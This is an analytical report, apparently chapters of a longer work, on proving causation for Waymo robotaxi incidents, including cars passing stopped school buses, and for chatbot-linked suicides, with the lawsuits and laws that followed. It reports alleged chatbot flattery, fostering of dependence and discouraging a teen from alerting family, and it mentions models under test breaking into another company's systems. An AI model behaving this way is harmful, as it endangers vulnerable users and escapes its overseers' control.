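A rough calculation, which comes from neither Waymo nor the investigators, suggests that a small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. If a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever speed it started from. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by

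17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car could therefore have stopped in the same distance from any speed up to

√253 ≈ 15.9 mph

The robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going about 1 mph slower. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the distance to spare.

The calculation assumes that the slower car is in the same place when she appears and brakes just as hard. This gives the slower car slightly too little room to brake, because it would cover less ground before its brakes came on. The calculation also depends on Waymo's figure for the impact speed. If the NTSB finds that the car hit her at 8 mph, the threshold falls to 15 mph.

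Suppose the robotaxi and Waymo's simulated human both brake as hard as the taxi outside the concert hall, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. The robotaxi then hits the child at 6 mph, and the simulated human at 14 mph, because the robotaxi brakes about 0.3 seconds sooner. With that extra delay, a human driving at 15 mph would have hit her at about 10 mph, and one driving faster than 12 or 13 mph could not have stopped in time. A human would have had to drive 3 or 4 mph slower than the robotaxi to make up for its quicker reactions. One who had slowed to 12 mph because of the children would have done better than the robotaxi, and one who drove past at the 25 mph limit would have done far worse.

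In reality, a slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out. Over the previous 100 feet, a car doing 15 mph would have fallen about half a second behind one doing 17. The girl had almost crossed the robotaxi's path when its right-hand side hit her, so she might have been clear before the slower car arrived. A car doing 25 mph would probably have passed before she stepped out, but that is no reason to drive faster near schools. Whether a car is in the way is mostly luck. A speed rule should depend on how often a car can stop for a child who might step out at any moment, and a slower car can stop more often.

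Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, reported that the board had concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's preliminary account contains no such conclusion. In September 2026 the board still had not published a probable cause. Newton also thought the robotaxi had probably broken the 15 mph limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned at the junction and was probably still speeding up, so it could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within 20 feet without accelerating unusually hard. The car's logs should show whether it exceeded the limit inside the zone.

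The logs can't show how fast a careful person would have been driving. It would help to measure how fast people drive along 24th Street at drop-off time, and how much they slow down when children are getting out of cars. Even then, investigators would have to decide whether to compare the robotaxi with a typical driver or a careful one. Public opinion may favour Waymo here, since people in the Cardiff experiments seemed to expect foresight mainly from humans.

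Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that critics called for Waymo to suspend its service. One minor injury is weak grounds for a suspension. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records showed only one earlier collision between a Waymo and a child. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles. But much less evidence would justify making the cars slow down near schools at drop-off time. Driving 500 feet at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than three seconds. Waymo could make that change across its fleet with a software update. The city could also lengthen the 15 mph zone, which would slow human drivers too.

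### Stopped school buses

Texas law is much clearer about school buses. When a bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers must stop and stay stopped. Legislators have already decided whether a robotaxi should have waited, so nobody has to simulate an attentive driver to find out.

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It waited briefly, then drove around the front of the bus while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

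The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin incidents, a robotaxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Officials found this pattern because one alarming video had prompted them to look for more cases.

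Waymo's software was designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo found that this had caused no trouble with stopped school buses until it changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the car would stop for a school bus, then drive on because the software classified the car as being in the bus's way. Knight Capital's losses also began when new code activated an old function.

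Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The comparison was simple for this fault because, as far as Waymo knew, the same cars had not behaved this way with the older prediction software. The remedy was also cheap and quick to apply.

But the violations continued. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

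The wrong answer was probably a but-for cause of this violation, since the car had stopped correctly and was waiting for a reply. The November update was meant to stop the software from moving the car out of a bus's way, so it could not prevent a person from misreading the picture. Two days later, another robotaxi passed an Austin school bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB added a further incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

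Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, in a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The five other vehicles that passed the bus in January make this plausible, but checking it would require knowing how often robotaxis meet stopped school buses. Twenty-five violations would be a failure rate of one in 100 over 2,500 encounters, but one in 10,000 over 250,000. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested the number of encounters for every car.

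As with Cruise, a good record would not excuse failing to fix a known fault. The law requires every driver to stop, and the standard for a machine is not lower just because many people break that law.

### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what had caused the later violations. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix.

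The later incidents show that the fix did not solve the whole problem, but their larger share does not prove that the recall failed, because they had more time to occur. The faulty software was widely used for about two months before the fix was complete, whereas the period after the fix included most of a school year. If there had been 20 violations in the first two months and 30 in the next six, for example, most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved. The public cannot work out the real rates because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

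Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. NHTSA can ask for a new or wider recall if it finds the first one inadequate. The NTSB may take longer, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

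In response, the government has relied heavily on existing powers, such as NHTSA's authority over recalls. Texas had passed a law earlier in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless cars and lets the state suspend that authorisation. Peña testified to a Senate committee in February 2026, where Waymo wanted to make the case for national rules on automated vehicles (Waymo, 2026).

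Waymo could have acted faster by pausing its service while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. A pause would certainly have prevented its cars from passing stopped school buses, but it would also have put some passengers into cars driven by people, who pass stopped buses too. The case for a pause became stronger in January, once it was clear that the first fix had not been enough and nobody could say when the violations would stop.

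A narrower rule would keep the car stationary until the bus folds its stop arm away, even if a remote assistant says the car can go. This would have prevented the violation on 12 January. The car would sometimes wait for a bus that had broken down or for something that was not a school bus, so it would need a way to get a second opinion after a minute or two. That delay would be worth accepting to avoid another wrong answer from a remote assistant while children are crossing.

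## Deaths linked to chatbots, 2024 to 2026: causation in court and the laws that followed

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families sued, and dozens of other people have since sued too. To win damages for a death, a family normally has to show that the chatbot made a difference to the outcome, which is harder than showing that a car did.

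### What would have taken the chatbot's place

Researchers can compare robotaxis with the human drivers they replace, because they know roughly how often human drivers crash. It is harder to say what a chatbot replaces. A teenager who confides in one late at night might otherwise have woken a parent, texted a friend, searched the web, waited to see a therapist or told nobody. The chatbot may look dangerous compared with a parent who would have found help, but useful compared with telling nobody. A search engine would probably have shown a crisis line, with much worse pages further down. Nobody knows which of these a particular person would have chosen, and the choice may have varied from night to night.

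The answer to whether a chatbot caused a death can also depend on whether the comparison is with no chatbot at all or with the same chatbot after the company has fixed one fault. A chatbot that ends the conversation when a user mentions suicide cannot encourage him, but it may leave him alone with the thought.

Families tend to start the comparison when the conversations with the chatbot began. The company usually wants to start it years earlier, when the person may already have been unwell, because a long history of illness makes the chatbot's part look smaller. In the crash outside the concert hall, by contrast, the taxi's operator wanted the comparison to start late, just before the impact.

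The claim that a suicide would have happened anyway is still a bold one, because follow-up studies have found that about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Many crises pass, so whether a person survives may depend on whether something delays them for a few hours or removes a reason to wait.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that she said her son had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with one of the chatbots. According to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers argued that the service misleadingly presented its chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. They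 also said the service had few or no ways to protect him or alert an adult.

Her case contains two counterfactual claims. One is that Setzer would have lived if he had never formed the attachment. The other is that he would have lived if an adult had known about it. The second is easier to support because it keeps his state of mind the same and adds only a warning to an adult who would have wanted to act.

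The defendants first argued that the case should be dismissed because the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument for the time being and treated the chatbot as a product (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025), which matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. But a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling only gave Garcia the chance to prove what had caused her son's death.

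She never had to, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case that month and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies settled several other families' suits at the same time. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the terms are secret.

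Even a published sum would be little evidence of the cause. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of losing $40 million at trial and expects to spend $4 million on lawyers. On average, it would save money by settling for anything under $12 million, even if it were sure that the death would have happened without the chatbot. A settlement also means no expert has to defend an opinion about the cause under cross-examination.

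### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending 3.7 hours a day on it by the following March. They blame features of GPT-4o that they say OpenAI designed to make users depend on it, including a memory of past conversations, human-sounding expressions of sympathy and a tendency to flatter. They also say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information that he used, and validated his plans.

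The Raines say that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor told them. Their lawyers repeatedly call the chatbot's design a "substantial factor" in his death. In California, that means a factor that contributed more than trivially to the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the family still has to address whether he would have died anyway.

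The lawyers propose several alternatives, including a version of ChatGPT that stops the conversation. OpenAI already had software that refused requests for copyrighted text, so this was technically possible. It might not have worked on the last night, because the final image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. An automatic stop would have had to act earlier, on the messages that scored above 90%. Adam might then have gone to another chatbot or to his brother.

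In a later version of the complaint, the family alleges that until May 2024, OpenAI's written guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the company replaced this instruction five days before it launched GPT-4o. An earlier version of the same product is a useful baseline, as it was for Waymo's school bus fault, because it shows the company could have acted differently. But models often don't follow such instructions in long conversations. The Raines cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o handled self-harm requests correctly every time when asked a single question but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges.

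Their best evidence is an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. Adam named this alternative himself, so nobody has to guess what he might have done instead. If he had left the sign, his parents would very probably have stepped in. It is less certain that he would have left it if ChatGPT had not asked him not to, though he had at least considered it.

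### OpenAI's answer

In its response, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company cited Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, including from "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Carrier Management, 2025). In the United States, anyone can call or text the 988 crisis line.

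Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant, but they don't show that he would have died without ChatGPT. In a 2023 national survey, about 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. About 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. Even if everyone who died had seriously considered suicide, they would be only about one in 2,000 of those who had. Adam's risk may have been far above that average.

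The same figures don't help the family much either. Very few teenagers who discuss suicide with a chatbot die, so the fact that a teenager had such conversations doesn't show that they caused his death. A jury would have to look at what ChatGPT wrote to this boy and when.

That makes the full record important. In OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company complained that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Both sides have reasons to quote selectively. The company could cite a hundred referrals as evidence of diligence and omit what came between them, while the family could quote a few terrible replies without the thousands of ordinary ones around them.

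According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers also said that Adam had disguised his intentions to get around warnings, which the family disputes. If he did, that weakens the claim that better detection would have saved him. But the 377 flagged messages suggest that he often did not disguise his intentions.

OpenAI also argued that Adam broke ChatGPT's terms of use, which ban using it for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer quotes the company's references to "unforeseeable" and "improper" use. This argument is about responsibility and has almost no bearing on what would have happened. The ban could have changed events only if Adam had read and obeyed it, or if OpenAI had enforced it. Product liability law also expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. The more than 100 referrals help OpenAI show that it took care, but they make it harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

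### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally held that a suicide broke the chain of causation, because the person who died had made a free choice. Someone whose carelessness had contributed to the death was therefore not liable, even if the death would not have happened without it. Courts made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have a duty to protect the people in their care, and for defendants whose wrongdoing had left the victim unable to resist the impulse to suicide.

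California's courts have kept much of this rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that a negligent defendant was liable for a suicide only if the injury caused an uncontrollable impulse, but that a defendant who meant to cause serious distress could be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a case about pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man, the state's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no general duty to refer suicidal people to a professional.

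*Nally* is a difficult precedent for the Raines, because a chatbot resembles an untrained counsellor more than a hospital. But they say that ChatGPT not only failed to refer their son for help but also made things worse. They are also suing over a product, which brings in the rules on defective design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, describes the families' approach as applying familiar doctrines to a new situation. Under one of these doctrines, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

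The old rule has a good reason behind it, since people might stop talking to anyone who seemed at risk if every unkind message before a suicide could lead to a lawsuit. That concern is weaker for a company that can test its product on thousands of simulated conversations before selling it. The rule also assumes that suicide is a free choice, which poorly describes many suicides, especially those of children.

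When a chatbot user kills someone else, the user's decision to kill comes between the chatbot and the death. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada raised similar questions.

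One series of conversations can also lead to two separate disputes about causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while a state court dealt with the suit over his mother's (Daily Journal, 2026). The judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything. A jury could reasonably decide that the chatbot contributed to one death but not the other.

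### Thirty-three cases

After a hearing in January 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated Raine's case with other suits against OpenAI so that one judge in San Francisco could manage them all. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the first twelve. Five of those eight were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

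In July, lawyers told the judge that the number of cases in the group could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury in these cases has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused a death.

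One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his father's account that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer. A court would need to know where those ideas came from. If Mathias brought them to the chatbot, he might otherwise have explored them with a book or a teacher. If ChatGPT introduced them and kept returning to them, his father has a much stronger case.

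Coordinating the 33 cases saves time because every family needs the same documents about how OpenAI designed and tested the model. It can't settle causation for all of them together. Evidence that GPT-4o flattered its users applies to every case, but each person had a different history and different people to turn to.

### Why the states have less to prove

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All of their attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims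 about safety.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It contrasts OpenAI's assurances to parents with a long list of alleged harms, including suicides and mass shootings. Under such a law, a state seeking penalties generally has to show that a company made statements likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, but not that those statements caused anyone's death.

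Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says that OpenAI never alerted the authorities to the specific and imminent plans of Joshua Enneking, who died in 2025 at the age of 26 (The Capitolist, *Florida sues OpenAI*, 2026). To win damages for his death on that basis, his family would need to show that an alert would have reached someone in time and that the response would have saved him. The state does not have to prove either to seek a penalty against OpenAI for misleading parents and other users.

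The Raines make a similar claim alongside their claim over the death. They say that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that Adam lost money by paying for a subscription from at least January 2025. A court could accept this and order a refund of a few monthly fees without deciding why he died.

Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled families as a separate violation, the maximum would be $100 million. The penalty would depend on how widely OpenAI spread a misleading statement, which may have little to do with how many people were harmed or died.

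The states still can't ignore causation. Florida's ten counts also include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks damages as well as penalties, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. To win those claims and recover damages, it will have to connect the product to actual harm. A court may also have to decide what "safe" means for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI promised that a specific safeguard would work and knew that it often failed, the answer is easy. If it only called ChatGPT safe for teenagers, the court may need to know whether teenagers are worse off with it.

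OpenAI said in its reply to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

Penalising Cruise for incomplete reports suited the offence, because regulators needed honest reports. But an order that only made OpenAI change its advertising would not change the chatbot.

### Seventy-two thousand deaths

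To judge whether chatbots leave teenagers or other users worse off, a court or legislature would want to know what happens to users as a whole. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate comes from OpenAI's own software, and even a small error rate can distort a count of something rare. If the software wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false alarms. Even an exact count of users in distress would not show how their conversations with ChatGPT affected them.

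Some of those people will die whatever the chatbot does. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate and the chatbot had no effect at all, the number of deaths among them each year would be

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be

72,000 × 0.01 = 720

In a 2025 interview, Altman made a similar estimate of about 1,500 deaths a week and said ChatGPT had probably not saved those people's lives. He compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that might have helped them, whereas the families' lawyers usually compare it with one that did no harm.

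By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Using that figure raises the two results to about 81,000 and 810.

The true baseline could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. The worldwide rate includes small children, who almost never die by suicide, and old people, whose rates are high in many countries. Neither group uses ChatGPT much. Rates also vary several-fold between countries. Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot, which would raise the rate among users.

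These uncertainties are much larger than the effect. The number of deaths would be 48,000 at an underlying rate of 6 per 100,000 and 96,000 at a rate of 12. An error of 24,000 in either direction is more than 30 times the 720 deaths that a 1% effect would cause or prevent. Comparing the suicide rates of users and non-users would therefore be almost useless for finding an effect of that size.

A randomised trial would avoid selection bias, but it would be impossibly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change, by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 1.7 billion people in each of two groups for a year. To detect a 10% change, it would need about 17 million in each.

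If chatbots raised the rate by 1% and never prevented a death, the probability that a typical user who died would have lived without the chatbot (the probability of necessity) would be only about 1%, so a family has to rely on the transcript to show causation. A regulator would have good reason to act on 720 additional deaths a year, but it has no way of counting them and can't rule out that chatbots prevent that many deaths, or several times as many.

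The number of lawsuits doesn't help either. Thirty-three cases, not all of them over deaths, are few compared with 72,000, but families sue only if they find the conversations and recognise what they mean. The Raines found their son's conversations only by searching his devices.

### Trials and surveys

Researchers have had to study outcomes more common than death. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. The trial involved 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points on a 27-point scale among those who used Therabot, compared with less than 3 points among those on a waiting list.

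That is a substantial benefit, but it is weak evidence about Adam Raine's situation. The trial compared the chatbot with no new treatment, the baseline most favourable to a chatbot. It excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and nobody monitored its users in that way.

Another trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

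Causation is also hard to establish from surveys. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but this may be because depressed people use AI more.

A 2024 study by Maples and colleagues is often cited as evidence that chatbots can prevent suicide. Of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. If they were right, chatbots may save many lives. However, the students could not check whether the thoughts would have stopped without Replika, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

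The nearest thing to a large cohort study comes from Denmark, where psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have been harmful, most often by reinforcing delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the real number is probably higher. The records also mention patients who found chatbots helpful. Without a similar group of patients who never used chatbots, the study can't show whether harm exceeded benefit.

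Other researchers test the chatbots' answers directly. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND put 30 questions about suicide to three popular chatbots (Fortune, 2025). The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions but were less consistent on slightly less direct ones. This kind of test is cheap and can identify a fault before anyone dies. It can't show how many people an answer would affect, and asking questions separately misses the problem the Raines describe, in which a model's replies get worse over a long conversation.

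Together, the studies give good evidence that some chatbots can relieve symptoms when used under supervision, and that unsupervised ones sometimes give dangerous answers. Nobody has reliable evidence about chatbots' net effect on suicide.

### The laws

New York passed the first of these laws, on AI companions, in May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued. It took effect in November. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. They must also remind users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

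California's SB 243 was already before the legislature when the Raines sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, a definition that probably includes ChatGPT. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

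| Provision | Where | Allegation it answers | Wider evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for suicidal users, with referral to crisis services | New York and California | Both complaints describe too little protection | Tests of chatbots' answers |
| Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | New York, and for known minors in California | Setzer's attachment to a character | Very little |
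| Limits on sexual content for known minors | California | Setzer's sexual conversations | Internal company documents |
| Yearly reports on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | California | OpenAI kept its warning signs to itself | The general lack of data |
| Age information sent from devices to apps, from January 2027 | California, under a separate law | The Raines' complaint about missing age checks | Concern about children online in general |

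The limits on sexual content have the strongest support from evidence other than the two deaths. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. They cited internal documents in which Meta allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A ban on such conversations can be justified without working out what would have happened if they had not taken place.

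The case for the reminders is much weaker, because they impose very little burden but probably also have very little benefit. The New York Times reported that Setzer knew the character was not a real person, and the service already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, so a reminder after three continuous hours would have appeared about once on an average day, if at all.

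Crisis referrals address only part of the complaints. Adam had already received more than 100 by OpenAI's count, so a law that required only a referral would have changed his conversations little. California's law also requires the protocol to aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which is close to what the Raines say went wrong.

Legislators removed some of the bill's more useful parts. The version the Los Angeles Times (2025) described in August would have required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The final law requires them to count referrals instead. A high count could mean that a chatbot is good at noticing distress, that its users are unusually distressed, or that it refers people who don't need it. The final law also dropped a restriction on unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, although both families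 blame design that encourages dependence. Washington state addressed such design in a 2026 law that, starting in 2027, restricts techniques for prolonging a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot.

Neither New York nor California requires a company to tell parents when a child seems suicidal, though that might have mattered most in both cases. OpenAI added parental controls with such alerts in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and said the following February that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Lawsuits and publicity seem to have changed these products faster than legislation did. But alerts can also harm a teenager whose distress comes from a violent parent, so a law requiring them would need an exception for this.

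On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing certain other dangers. No developer can guarantee that a language model meets that standard, and Newsom said the bill could lead to a total ban for minors. He did sign AB 316, which prevents a company from defending itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously. That law expressly lets companies dispute causation, so OpenAI can still argue that Adam would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT.

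Parents from both families testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

A ban for minors would probably have prevented Setzer's attachment, if he had not found a way around it. It might also cut off teenagers who would confide in nobody else, and the evidence can't show whether they outnumber those it would protect. It would not help adults, who made up three of the five deaths in the first group of California cases. The AI LEAD Act would leave causation to be argued case by case, which suits a product that may help most users but severely harm a few.

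In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and monitor the chatbots' effects on children. The commission can demand such information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so it doesn't need to first establish whether chatbots cause deaths.

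The companies' answers could be more useful than any count of referrals if they show what happened when a safeguard changed. A company that gives parental alerts to some families a few months before others could compare how often the two groups need emergency care for self-harm, if hospitals and families agreed to share the records. These visits are far more common than suicides, so the comparison could reveal an effect that a count of suicides would not.

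## Three incidents of 2026 in which one party held the evidence: Tumbler Ridge, Minab and Hugging Face

Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations with ChatGPT because they searched his devices. After three incidents in 2026, people who wanted to know what had gone wrong had to ask an organisation that might be at fault. OpenAI had the killer's chat logs after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Pentagon had the findings on an American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. OpenAI also had most of the records when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

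### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. The B.C. government (2026) reported 27 people wounded.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims. OpenAI's policy called for a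 report only if there was an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI confirmed that its staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not warrant it, and that it banned the account (*ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*, CP24, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

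The two sides disagree about who made the decision. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended alerting the RCMP.

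### One telephone call

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). For a call to have prevented the shooting, the police would have had to follow it up, find grounds to intervene, and do something that still made a difference eight months later.

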